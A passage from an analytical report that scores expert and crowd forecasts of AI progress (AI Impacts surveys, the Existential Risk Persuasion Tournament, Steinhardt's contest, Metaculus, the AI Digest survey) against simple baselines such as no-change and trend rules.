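| Dates 1.5 times as distant | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.243 | 0.231 |
| Dates 1.5 times as close | 0.29 | 0.253 | 0.246 |
| Shuffled | 0.31 (one shuffle) | 0.267 (average) | 0.268 (average) |

Levermore says he rounded forecasts below 10 per cent up to 10. Rounding them down to zero instead gives his 0.27 for the more distant dates, so he may have used a different rule there. Neither rule, applied to his table, gives his 0.29 for the closer dates. The original dates still score best in every column, but with straight lines the margins are only 0.015 and 0.030.

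The scores suggest that researchers in 2016 had a good sense of how much AI would achieve in the next five or six years, but offer little evidence that they knew which tasks would come first. With straight lines, the experts' average probability was 29 per cent. Replacing all 32 forecasts with that average, which requires no knowledge of the outcomes, gives a score of 0.216, the same as the forecasts themselves. The experts' overconfidence roughly cancelled out the benefit of what they knew about the differences between tasks.

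The researchers judged the pace of progress well, but this counts as only one success because all 32 forecasts were scored over the same few years. Their median dates imply that about 18 milestones would be achieved by mid-2026, so scoring the forecasts again then would show whether progress has kept to that pace.

### Disputed verdicts

The 1 per cent advantage depends on a few yes-or-no judgments on which reasonable people disagree. Levermore first counted the StarCraft milestone as achieved and the one for explaining a game as not achieved, then reversed both after readers objected. DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8 per cent of human players, but the milestone required beating the best. He changed his mind about explaining a game after ChatGPT explained its own moves to him.

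The high-school essay milestone, which required AI to write a history essay that would get high marks, is even harder to score. Levermore counted it as not achieved because he could find no public case of a wholly machine-written essay that had earned such marks. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, counted it as achieved in 2023. The experts had given it an even chance of happening within seven years, so by his dating they got the year exactly right. But counting it as achieved makes their Brier score worse, because Levermore's rule had converted their forecast to a probability of 10 per cent.

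| Verdicts | Experts' score | Same probability for all, set to the true rate | Experts' skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levermore's first version | 0.188 | 0.215 | 13 per cent |
| Levermore's final version | 0.213 | 0.215 | 1 per cent |
| Final version, with the essay achieved | 0.238 | 0.226 | −5 per cent |

Also counting the Atari milestone, which Zhang and colleagues consider achieved, would lower the skill score to −12 per cent. Whether the experts did slightly better or slightly worse than a constant forecast can therefore depend on how one or two milestones are judged.

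Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts and Levermore disagreed about how to read the programming milestone, which described a system that writes sorting code when given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Language models' training data includes many sorting programs. Stein-Perlman thought this ruled the models out, while Levermore thought the restriction applied only to the instructions a trained system receives. The experts had given this milestone a low probability, so Stein-Perlman's stricter reading would improve their score.

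Alexander judged the 2016 forecasts "just right" overall. Going by the median dates alone, he counted six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late. He found one outcome, for Angry Birds, that fell outside the experts' 90 per cent confidence range.

He counted early and late milestones before most of the forecast dates had passed. Respondents had forecast 15 of the milestones for 2026. By 2023, six of these had already arrived early, but none could yet be late. The count will therefore lean towards "AI was faster than expected" until those dates have passed.

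### The 2022 survey and things that had already happened

Alexander wrote that he would be in awe of these experts "if not for the second survey". In 2022, Katja Grace's team asked the same questions again. Only 45 of the about 740 respondents had taken part in 2016.

To keep the two surveys comparable, the team left in milestones that AI had already achieved. The program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals at poker in 2019, and all three judges Alexander cites agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The 2022 respondents predicted that AI would reach this milestone in 2027. They also predicted 2025 for sorting images into new categories and writing simple Python code, though Alexander dates both to 2021. A baseline that used news reports to identify milestones already achieved would have been more accurate on these questions.

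One possible explanation is that respondents who saw a finished task in a list of future ones assumed the organisers meant something harder. Alexander checked this using five more milestones, which the judges ruled that ChatGPT met when it came out about three months after the survey closed. These tasks were still unfinished during the survey, so respondents had no reason to suspect a trick, yet they had put them four, five, five, nine and ten years away.

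By his count, nine milestones arrived earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none arrived on time or late. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving so early. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to master the tasks and the actual order. Respondents again expected AI to master Angry Birds first.

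These figures somewhat exaggerate the failure. Hardly any of the 2022 forecast dates had passed when Alexander wrote, so almost no milestone could have been late. More than twenty tasks remained unachieved in early 2023, and respondents who gave them a low chance of happening so soon were right. Alexander's grading is also inconsistent, since he marks transcription and the video task as achieved in his 2016 table but not in his 2022 one. Still, the forecasts for poker and for ChatGPT's milestones are bad on any grading.

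Alexander explains the difference between the two surveys with a version of Platt's law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to put it about thirty years away. He suggests that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, with about three for tasks that sound easy, five to ten for middling ones, and about fifty for hard ones. If the middling tasks happen in 2022 and 2023, these answers look prescient when given in 2016 but foolish when given in 2022.

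The data partly fit this. The median date moved three years between the surveys, which were six years apart. It would have moved six years if respondents had always placed the milestone the same number of years ahead, and not at all if they had kept to fixed dates.

A simple baseline for the 2016 forecasts is to give the most common answer for every task, which was five years for a 10 per cent chance and ten years for a 50 per cent chance. This would have scored 0.245 on Levermore's verdicts, worse than the experts' 0.216, with straight-line interpolation for both. The experts did better mainly because they put some tasks less than ten years away, which raised their average probability.

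People who forecast regularly beat a simple rule on AI questions, according to figures Alexander takes from the forecaster Vasco Grilo. Grilo compared Metaculus community forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession on 1,373 yes-or-no questions. The forecasts scored better than the rule by 1.25 points overall and by 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. AI may be harder to forecast, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

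### Dates that keep coming closer

The surveys' most quoted forecast, of when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, can't be scored yet. But Grace and her colleagues have asked for it four times, most recently in December 2024. AI Impacts published that round in September 2026.

| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
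|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for the last round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. The gap between the columns is the framing effect that appears in all four surveys.

In the six years after the first survey, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved earlier by only two years. It then moved earlier by twelve years between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, and by another five in 2024. The forecast wait has shrunk from 45 years to 18, so respondents are no longer just repeating a comfortable number of years.

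Forecasters normally revise when news arrives, but one who makes full use of the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because she would already have made the change. Three moves towards earlier dates are therefore weak evidence that the earlier groups reacted too slowly to information they already had. The evidence is weak because all three moves would be towards earlier dates one time in eight if earlier and later were equally likely, and because each survey questioned a somewhat different set of people.

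The sample also has limits. Portfolio reports that the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who were supposed to have published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The organisers think the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. If those researchers know more about what is coming, surveys of published authors may have become a poorer guide to expert opinion as progress sped up.

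### Mathematics

In 2016, respondents expected mathematics to take AI longer than almost anything else. They gave AI an even chance of proving new theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal by 2066, and of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a notoriously hard competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, by 2051. Six years later, the two dates were 2037 and 2027. These shifts of 29 and 24 years were by far the largest between the two surveys, while many other dates moved later.

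The December 2024 survey also covered a harder achievement, solving an open mathematics problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a median date of about 2054, about thirty years after the survey, which is consistent with Platt's law.

On 8 September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had solved one of the seven problems in 88 hours. The problem is whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. OpenAI's proof is meant to show a case in which they do. According to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*, the mathematician Alain Connes called the seven problems "totally inaccessible to computers" when the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them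 in 2000.

How badly the 2024 respondents missed depends partly on the probability they gave to an early solution, which can't be inferred from a median alone. If they thought the chance was the same every year, an even chance within thirty years implies a 4.5 per cent chance by the end of 2026. Laplace's rule gives 7 per cent for the same two years if the count starts in 2000, and 40 per cent if it starts in 2023. Assuming a constant yearly chance, the experts' forecast was no better than a base-rate baseline. If the proof stands, both did poorly, with Brier scores of 0.91 for the experts and 0.86 for Laplace's rule counted from 2000.

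The Navier–Stokes proof may not stand. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treats the problem as solved but adds that the result is "not without controversy". Todd wrote in late October that nobody had formally validated the proof yet and that doing so could take several years. He also said that AI had by then solved hundreds of other important open problems. If even a few of those results hold up and matter enough to mathematicians, a median date of 2054 was far too late, even if the Navier–Stokes proof fails.

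The 2016 forecast for new theorems was less bad. Respondents gave the milestone a 10 per cent chance of being reached by 2026, and a single event happening after a 10 per cent forecast is compatible with good calibration.

A scorer would also have to decide how much human help to allow. Metz (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*, reports that OpenAI set large teams of AI agents to work on the problem and that its researchers passed key ideas from one team to another, a role they compare to a bumblebee carrying pollen. Someone who forecast that AI would solve the problem unaided could argue that it still hasn't done so.

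The same difficulty has come up with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page that collects news headlines, lists reports from early December 2026 that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude had posted a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to one headline, the check took less than 48 hours, but a headline is weak evidence for such a major result. The Clay Institute's president reportedly told the BBC that its prize rules predate AI, and the institute has not decided who would get the million dollars. A computer can confirm that a Lean proof follows from its stated assumptions, but people still have to check that the proved statement is the Riemann hypothesis and work out how much of the work Claude did.

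## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament against two simple rules

The 2016 survey took each researcher about twelve minutes, so its respondents may have known more than their answers showed. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a contest in which participants worked on their forecasts for up to four months, argued about them in teams and could win money. Tetlock, whose earlier study found that political experts forecast less accurately than simple extrapolation, helped to run it. The institute later compared the forecasts with a no-change rule and a trend rule.

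### Who took part and what they could win

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) covered threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters and half were domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's publications differ on the exact split. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while the institute's announcement of the accuracy results gives 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). One of them evidently has the numbers swapped, but the groups are so close in size that this makes little difference to the comparison.

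Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to long-run questions, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find earlier events that indicate how the long run will go. The XPT's organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts about that year, so they offered several kinds of reward. They promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They also offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

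Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions online in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the idea was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead them to agree on good forecasts. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. Several participants described the discussions in comments on the institute's announcement. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback and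 forgetting the details in the meantime. Another wished for live calls instead of comment threads.

The experts who finished may not be typical of their fields. A commenter on the same announcement gives dropout rates of 51 per cent for experts and 19 per cent for superforecasters. Another commenter, quoting the institute's report, writes that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Concern about advanced AI is common in that movement, so some of the differences between the two groups may come from social ties rather than professional knowledge.

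Sources also differ on the number of questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives 59, while the institute gives 172, probably because the institute counts a question asked about 2024, 2030 and 2050 as three. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had known outcomes. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

### How accurate the forecasters were

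*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its September 2025 report, gives differences in accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary from person to person. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the average does better than about 84 per cent of participants.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
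| Most accurate group of participants against the least accurate | 0.18 standard deviations apart |
| Educated members of the public against the median participant | 1.82 standard deviations worse |
| Individual participants against the no-change rule | Failed to beat it |
| Individual participants against the trend rule | Failed to beat it |
| Median forecast against individual participants | About 1 standard deviation better |
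| Median forecast against the no-change rule | Weak evidence that the median was better |
| Median forecast against the trend rule | No evidence that the median was better |

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between them was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and the institute found that it was not statistically significant. Either specialist knowledge and general forecasting skill helped about equally on these questions, or neither helped much.

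The public's results suggest that at least one of them had some value, because the institute puts its public sample at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But members of the public answered a survey, while the participants spent months reading, writing and arguing, so some of the gap probably comes from effort. The commenter who gave the dropout rates proposed a fairer comparison, which would recruit academics from unrelated fields and put them through the whole tournament.

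Someone with no expertise could have done at least as well as a typical participant by looking up the latest figures and submitting them as forecasts.

### What the median adds

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped far more than choosing between experts and superforecasters, because people's errors partly cancel out. If one person's estimate is too high because she read an optimistic article and another's is too low because he misread a graph, the median can avoid both mistakes.

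The median forecast doesn't always score better than the individual forecasters do on average. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 10, 30 and 80 per cent. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores average 0.247 and the median scores 0.09. If it does happen, their scores average 0.447 and the median scores 0.49, which is slightly worse, because only the outlier was right. Over many questions, the median does better as long as outliers are usually wrong.

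Taking the median also can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares. Both groups in the tournament expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. Adding another hundred people with the same expectations would have made the median steadier but no more accurate.

The median forecast's gain of one standard deviation means it did about as well as a forecaster at the 84th percentile, but it had no demonstrable advantage over the trend rule. This suggests that someone who mechanically extended past data would have finished well above the middle of the field, though 38 questions are too few to say exactly where.

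### Rare events and slow variables

The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly.

The no-change rule forecasts a zero chance of the event, so if the event doesn't happen, the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and nobody can beat it. An expert who gives the event a 2 per cent chance scores 0.0004, which is excellent but still worse. Her estimate may be right, but a scorer would need many similar questions, including a few where the disaster happened, to show that it was better than the rule's.

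These tiny losses hardly matter if the scorer averages Brier scores. They can matter a great deal if the scorer first standardises each question, dividing differences in accuracy by how much the forecasters' scores varied on that question. Some adjustment of this kind is necessary when one answer is in dollars per kilogram and another in tonnes. Here is an invented example in which three people forecast a rare event that doesn't happen and an AI milestone that does:

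| Question | Forecasts | Average Brier score | No-change rule's Brier score | Rule against the average, in Brier points | Rule against the average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare event, doesn't happen | 1, 2 and 5 per cent | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 better | 0.9 better |
| AI milestone, happens | 10, 20 and 30 per cent | 0.647 | 1 | 0.353 worse | 2.7 worse |

In Brier points, the rule would need about 350 uneventful questions to make up for missing one milestone, but only three after standardising. The institute's summary doesn't give the formula, so it is unclear how much the rare events helped the rules. It describes the trend rule only as an extension of the current trend, without specifying the time window or the type of curve, and either choice can change a forecast a great deal.

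The questions about slow-moving quantities are a fairer test, because a forecaster who knows that something changes slowly can say so. On two climate questions, the participants didn't:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

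The experts' median forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. A no-change forecast would have been more accurate than both unless the world's plants were capturing more than 0.32 million tonnes at the time of the tournament, 32 times what they captured two years later. For hydrogen, a no-change forecast would have been closer than either median if the starting price was between $4.50 and $10.50.

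The organisers' choice of questions can't explain these errors, since the participants could have predicted little change. They predicted rapid growth instead, perhaps because they took companies' announced plans at face value. The experts did worse than the generalists on both questions.

### What the forecasters expected of AI

On AI, both groups made the opposite mistake, and the experts did better. The institute gives figures for four results. Three are scores on language model benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

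| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Experts' probability as a multiple of superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2 per cent | 25 per cent | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1 per cent | 43.5 per cent | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3 per cent | 8.6 per cent | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7 per cent | 24.6 per cent | 2.5 |

The institute calls these the probabilities that forecasters assigned to the outcomes. For a benchmark, that could mean either the chance of a score within a certain band, such as 85 to 90 per cent, or the chance of a score at least as high as the one achieved.

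The random baseline depends on which of these the figures mean. If they refer to bands, it also depends on how many bands there were. Spreading probability evenly over five bands gives each one 20 per cent, which is far better than the superforecasters' 9.3 per cent on MATH, but spreading it over twenty gives each one 5 per cent, which is worse. If the figures mean "at least this high", someone who spread her probability evenly from 0 to 100 would give a 10 per cent chance to a score of 90 or more, and 20 per cent to a score of 80 or more.

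The institute's summary doesn't define the term, but "at least this high" fits better. The institute says all three benchmark scores were significantly higher than forecasters had anticipated. That description makes more sense if experts gave a 43.5 per cent chance to a QuALITY score at least as high as the actual one, which would put the result a little above their median, than if they gave 43.5 per cent to the exact band in which the score fell. The olympiad question asked for a year, so its figures most naturally mean the chance of a gold medal by 2025.

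On this reading, the probabilities a well-calibrated forecaster gave to results at least as high as the actual ones should average about 50 per cent over many questions, not 100, because results are sometimes higher than she expected and sometimes lower. The superforecasters' four figures averaged 9.7 per cent, and none was above 20.1. If the questions were unrelated, a well-calibrated forecaster would have all four figures that low only about one time in 600. The experts' four figures were all 43.5 per cent or lower, which would happen about one time in 28.

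But the questions were closely related, because better language models raised the scores on all of them. If a single unexpected jump in progress caused all four surprises, a well-calibrated forecaster could be this wrong as often as one time in five with the superforecasters' figures, and more than two times in five with the experts'. The true odds are somewhere between these and the odds if the questions were independent. The superforecasters therefore fairly clearly expected too little progress, while the experts may have been only a little too cautious.

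The olympiad result also makes the forecasters look worse than a full set of such questions would. A question about the year of an event can be settled early only if the event happens. If AI had not won gold by 2025, the question would still have been open, and the forecasters would not yet have got credit for their caution. Alexander's count of milestones that arrived early has the same bias, but the benchmark questions don't, because they were settled on fixed dates whatever the scores.

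### Did the experts know more about AI?

Domain experts gave each of the four AI results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is a large advantage under the logarithmic score. If the experts' knowledge of the field explains this advantage, it is some of the better evidence that AI expertise improves forecasts of AI.

The climate questions suggest that experts may have done better on AI because people who choose to work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it. Experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters did in hydrogen, carbon capture and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow. If optimism explains the result, the experts would have done better on AI whether or not they understood why it would improve.

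A year of disappointing AI progress would help distinguish the two explanations, because experts with real insight would lower their forecasts beforehand, while those who were merely enthusiastic would forecast too much progress, as they did on carbon capture. The four AI results can't separate the explanations, since all of them were higher or earlier than forecasters expected. Nor can the groups' nearly equal results over all 38 questions, since that average may combine an advantage on AI with a disadvantage elsewhere.

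Superforecasters' caution hurt their accuracy in the same way. Their habit of starting from base rates probably helped on carbon capture, where their forecast was too high but only about half the experts'. Before 2022, no AI had come close to winning an olympiad gold medal, so the same habit led them to give that outcome a probability of 2.3 per cent.

### The two rules on the AI questions

The institute's summary compares the rules with the forecasters only across all 38 questions, so it doesn't show how the rules did on the AI questions. One can still work out most of the answer for the no-change rule.

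The results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY were higher than the forecasters' medians, so as long as the forecasters expected some progress, their medians were closer to the results than a forecast of no change. On the olympiad, the no-change rule assigns zero probability to a gold medal by 2025 and gets the worst possible Brier score, 1. The superforecasters' 2.3 per cent scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6 per cent scores 0.84. Both groups beat the rule on all four results, but a coin-toss forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25 on the olympiad, much better than either group.

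The trend rule is harder to judge. Suppose the forecasters' median for a benchmark was 70 per cent and the result was 90. Any trend forecast above 70, up to the maximum score of 100, would have been closer. Because the forecasters were too low on all three benchmarks, a rule that extended a recent period of fast improvement could well have beaten them, while one fitted to a longer and slower period might have done worse. The olympiad question had no obvious series to extend, since an AI either wins a gold medal or doesn't.

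### Does the ruler know as much as the experts?

The tournament's results could mean either that the experts know no more about the next two or three years than someone who extends past trends in a straight line, or that the organisers happened to ask questions on which this method does well.

The second reading is right about rare events. The XPT included questions about catastrophes, and few catastrophes happen in most periods of two or three years. Losing to a forecast of "never" over so short a time is very weak evidence about whether someone understands nuclear war. The AI experts did beat the no-change rule on the four AI results, so the overall result doesn't justify saying that they can't.

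But some of the questions were fair to the experts. A specialist in carbon capture should know how slowly plants get built, and that would have been enough to match the simple rule. The trend rule, which doesn't assume that everything stays the same, also did at least as well as individual participants. AI progress sped up and climate technology slowed down, so experts who could foresee such changes should have had an advantage on both subjects. They missed both changes, although on AI they missed by less than the superforecasters.

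On the tournament's AI questions, experts anticipated more of the actual progress than skilled generalists did, and both groups' forecasts were more accurate than a forecast of no change. It is still unknown whether either group beat a sensible extrapolation of the trend.

The next large set of questions will be settled in 2030 and has a similar mix. Some concern the share of people in work in rich countries and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. These shares normally change slowly, which should again favour the rules. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. If he doesn't, the no-change rule will score a perfect 0, the superforecasters 0.0001 and the experts 0.0081. If he does, the rule will score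 1, the superforecasters 0.98 and the experts 0.83.

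## Forecasts of benchmark scores, 2021 to 2026

XPT forecasters predicted benchmark scores only for 2024 and 2030, so their AI forecasts have been checked against just one round of results. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, had already started collecting forecasts for two of the XPT's benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, with a result due every June. Later surveys have covered newer benchmarks, so forecasters' performance can be compared across years and against different baselines.

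### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. The 60 to 70 participants predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a test of recognising what happens in videos, and a test of classifying images altered to fool the model.

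The errors below come from subtracting Steinhardt's figures for the first year from one another.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error of the forecast | Error of always saying 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | 37.6 | 0.3 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Videos | 73.0 | 75.3 | 2.3 | 25.3 |
| Altered images | 70.4 | 66.6 | 3.8 | 16.6 |
| Mean | | | 13.5 | 14.9 |

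Random guesses from 0 to 100 for each benchmark would have missed by 28 points on average, so the forecasters easily beat random guessing. They barely beat a guess of 50 for every benchmark, although that guess would have been very lucky on MATH. The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent ranges.

The MATH result depended heavily on the deadline. The best score was 6.9 per cent when the forecasters answered, and it stayed at about 7 per cent until Google published a score of 50.3 per cent for its model Minerva on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been slightly too high, and a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right.

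The contestants' forecasts for later years were also much too low, so timing alone doesn't explain the first result. They expected scores on MATH of 21 per cent in 2023 and 52 per cent in 2025. The best score was 69.6 per cent in June 2023, and the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) closed at 94.8 per cent in January 2025. When Steinhardt first saw the 52 per cent forecast, he thought it was surprisingly high.

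Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the contestants, but he had no recorded forecasts to prove it. He therefore published his own forecasts for June 2023 in July 2022. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result, 86.4 per cent, at the 66th. His median forecast was therefore slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU.

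His method required expertise. For MATH, he listed ways in which a new model might improve, such as a larger size or better prompts, and guessed how many points each would add. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, and the actual gain was 19. He later found that most of the improvements on his list had happened, but that he had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data.

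The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt. It expected slightly more progress than he did, and Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* lists a median of 76.3 per cent for the 2023 result, almost 7 points too high. The Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median was 72.5 per cent in July 2022, when Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2 per cent.

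Steinhardt also ranked the XPT's AI experts below Metaculus and himself but above its superforecasters. The XPT had asked about 2024, which hadn't happened yet, so he judged its forecasts by how closely they matched newer ones from Metaculus. That is weak evidence by itself, but the AI experts also ranked above the superforecasters once the 2024 results were known.

Before the XPT's discussions began, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at only 55 per cent. Minerva scored 50.3 per cent at about the time those answers were due. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better than the superforecasters simply because they had heard about Minerva.

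One participant in both contests wrote that he skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. When people like him are excluded or choose not to forecast, contest results will understate how much the best-informed experts know.

### Metaculus's record on AI

In 2023, Metaculus scored its forecasts on all 152 of its AI questions with known answers. It scored the median of its users' forecasts and the output of its own formula, which gives more weight to users with good records and makes the combined forecast more extreme.

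| Forecast | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 88 numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Users' median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus's formula | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No knowledge | 0.25 | 0.172 |

On the numerical questions, a "no knowledge" forecast spreads probability evenly over the question's allowed range, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The users' median forecast has a skill score of 0.17 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.44 on the numerical ones.

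Metaculus published these figures because an earlier analysis had called its AI forecasts "near chance", based on a score of 0.237 for a smaller set of questions. In its defence, Metaculus ran a simulation in which each event happened with the probability its users had predicted. Even then, their score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The simulation shows that a modest Brier score can come from hard questions, but also that 64 questions are too few to prove much.

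The skill score for numerical questions may overstate forecasters' skill. The question writer chooses the range, and a forecast spread evenly over a very wide range is easy to beat. Metaculus also averaged each forecast over the whole time a question was open, including the last weeks, when some answers are nearly known. It scored its own forecasts, using code it had not yet published.

Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, applied a base-rate baseline, Laplace's rule of succession, to each category of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. The rule scored 0.248 in the AI categories, practically the same as always saying 50 per cent, so it is no harder to beat on these questions.

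*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored forecasts on 69 resolved questions from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. It used a logarithmic score on which higher is better and a forecast that spreads probability evenly across the possible answers gets zero. The forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's numerical questions, and about 70 per cent of them beat the even spread. Prieto concludes that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance", even though forecasters could win prize money.

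Prieto found no overall tendency to expect too much or too little, because forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. He doubts that all of these questions measured AI progress. Some were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines.

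### The AI Digest survey for 2025

None of these studies compares forecasts with a no-change baseline. The AI Digest survey allows that comparison, because its organisers published the starting scores.

Epoch AI describes the 421 respondents as mostly junior people who take the risks of AI very seriously. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X. Seventy-three per cent said they had professional or academic experience of AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Respondents as a group expected much faster progress than the published researchers in Grace's surveys, so their accuracy is weak evidence about the accuracy of AI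 experts in general.

The survey's joint forecast was the median of the respondents' median forecasts. The table compares it with simple rules on the four benchmarks whose scores are percentages. The errors are this report's own calculations from Epoch AI's scores. Numbers in brackets use Epoch AI's starting scores for the period after OpenAI announced o3.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Error of the median | Error of always saying 50 | Average error of a random number | Error of no change |
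|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55 (71.7) | 88 | 80.9 | 7.1 | 30.9 | 34.5 | 25.9 (9.2) |
| Cybench | 35 | 62 | 82 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 35.2 | 47.0 |
| OSWorld | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | 12.6 | 22.6 | 30.1 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 2 (24) | 40 | 40.7 | 0.7 | 9.3 | 25.9 | 38.7 (16.7) |
| Mean | | | | 10.1 | 23.7 | 31.4 | 39.9 (30.3) |

The median forecast beat every rule on every benchmark. Its average error was less than half that of always forecasting 50 and about a quarter that of the no-change rule. The no-change rule did worse than picking numbers at random, because the starting scores were low and progress was fast. With the later starting scores, it did about as well as picking at random.

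Some starting scores are disputed, but using 62 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, 45 for Cybench and 24 for FrontierMath still gives the no-change rule an average error of 30 points. Using OSWorld's first reported result, 66.3 per cent, would have reduced the forecasters' average error to 8.5 points.

The respondents deserve less credit for predicting how scores would differ between benchmarks. With hindsight, the best single forecast for all four benchmarks was any score from 72.6 to 80.9. It would have missed by 12.4 points on average, only slightly more than the median forecasts did. Most of the respondents' advantage over it came from knowing that FrontierMath was much harder than the other three, which the starting scores already showed.

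Their near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was also partly luck. The median of the answers given before o3 was about 30 points too low, and the median of those given afterwards was about 10 points too high. Replacing the 0.7 in the table with the first error would raise the average error to 17 points, and replacing it with the second would raise it to 12.

### Against a trend

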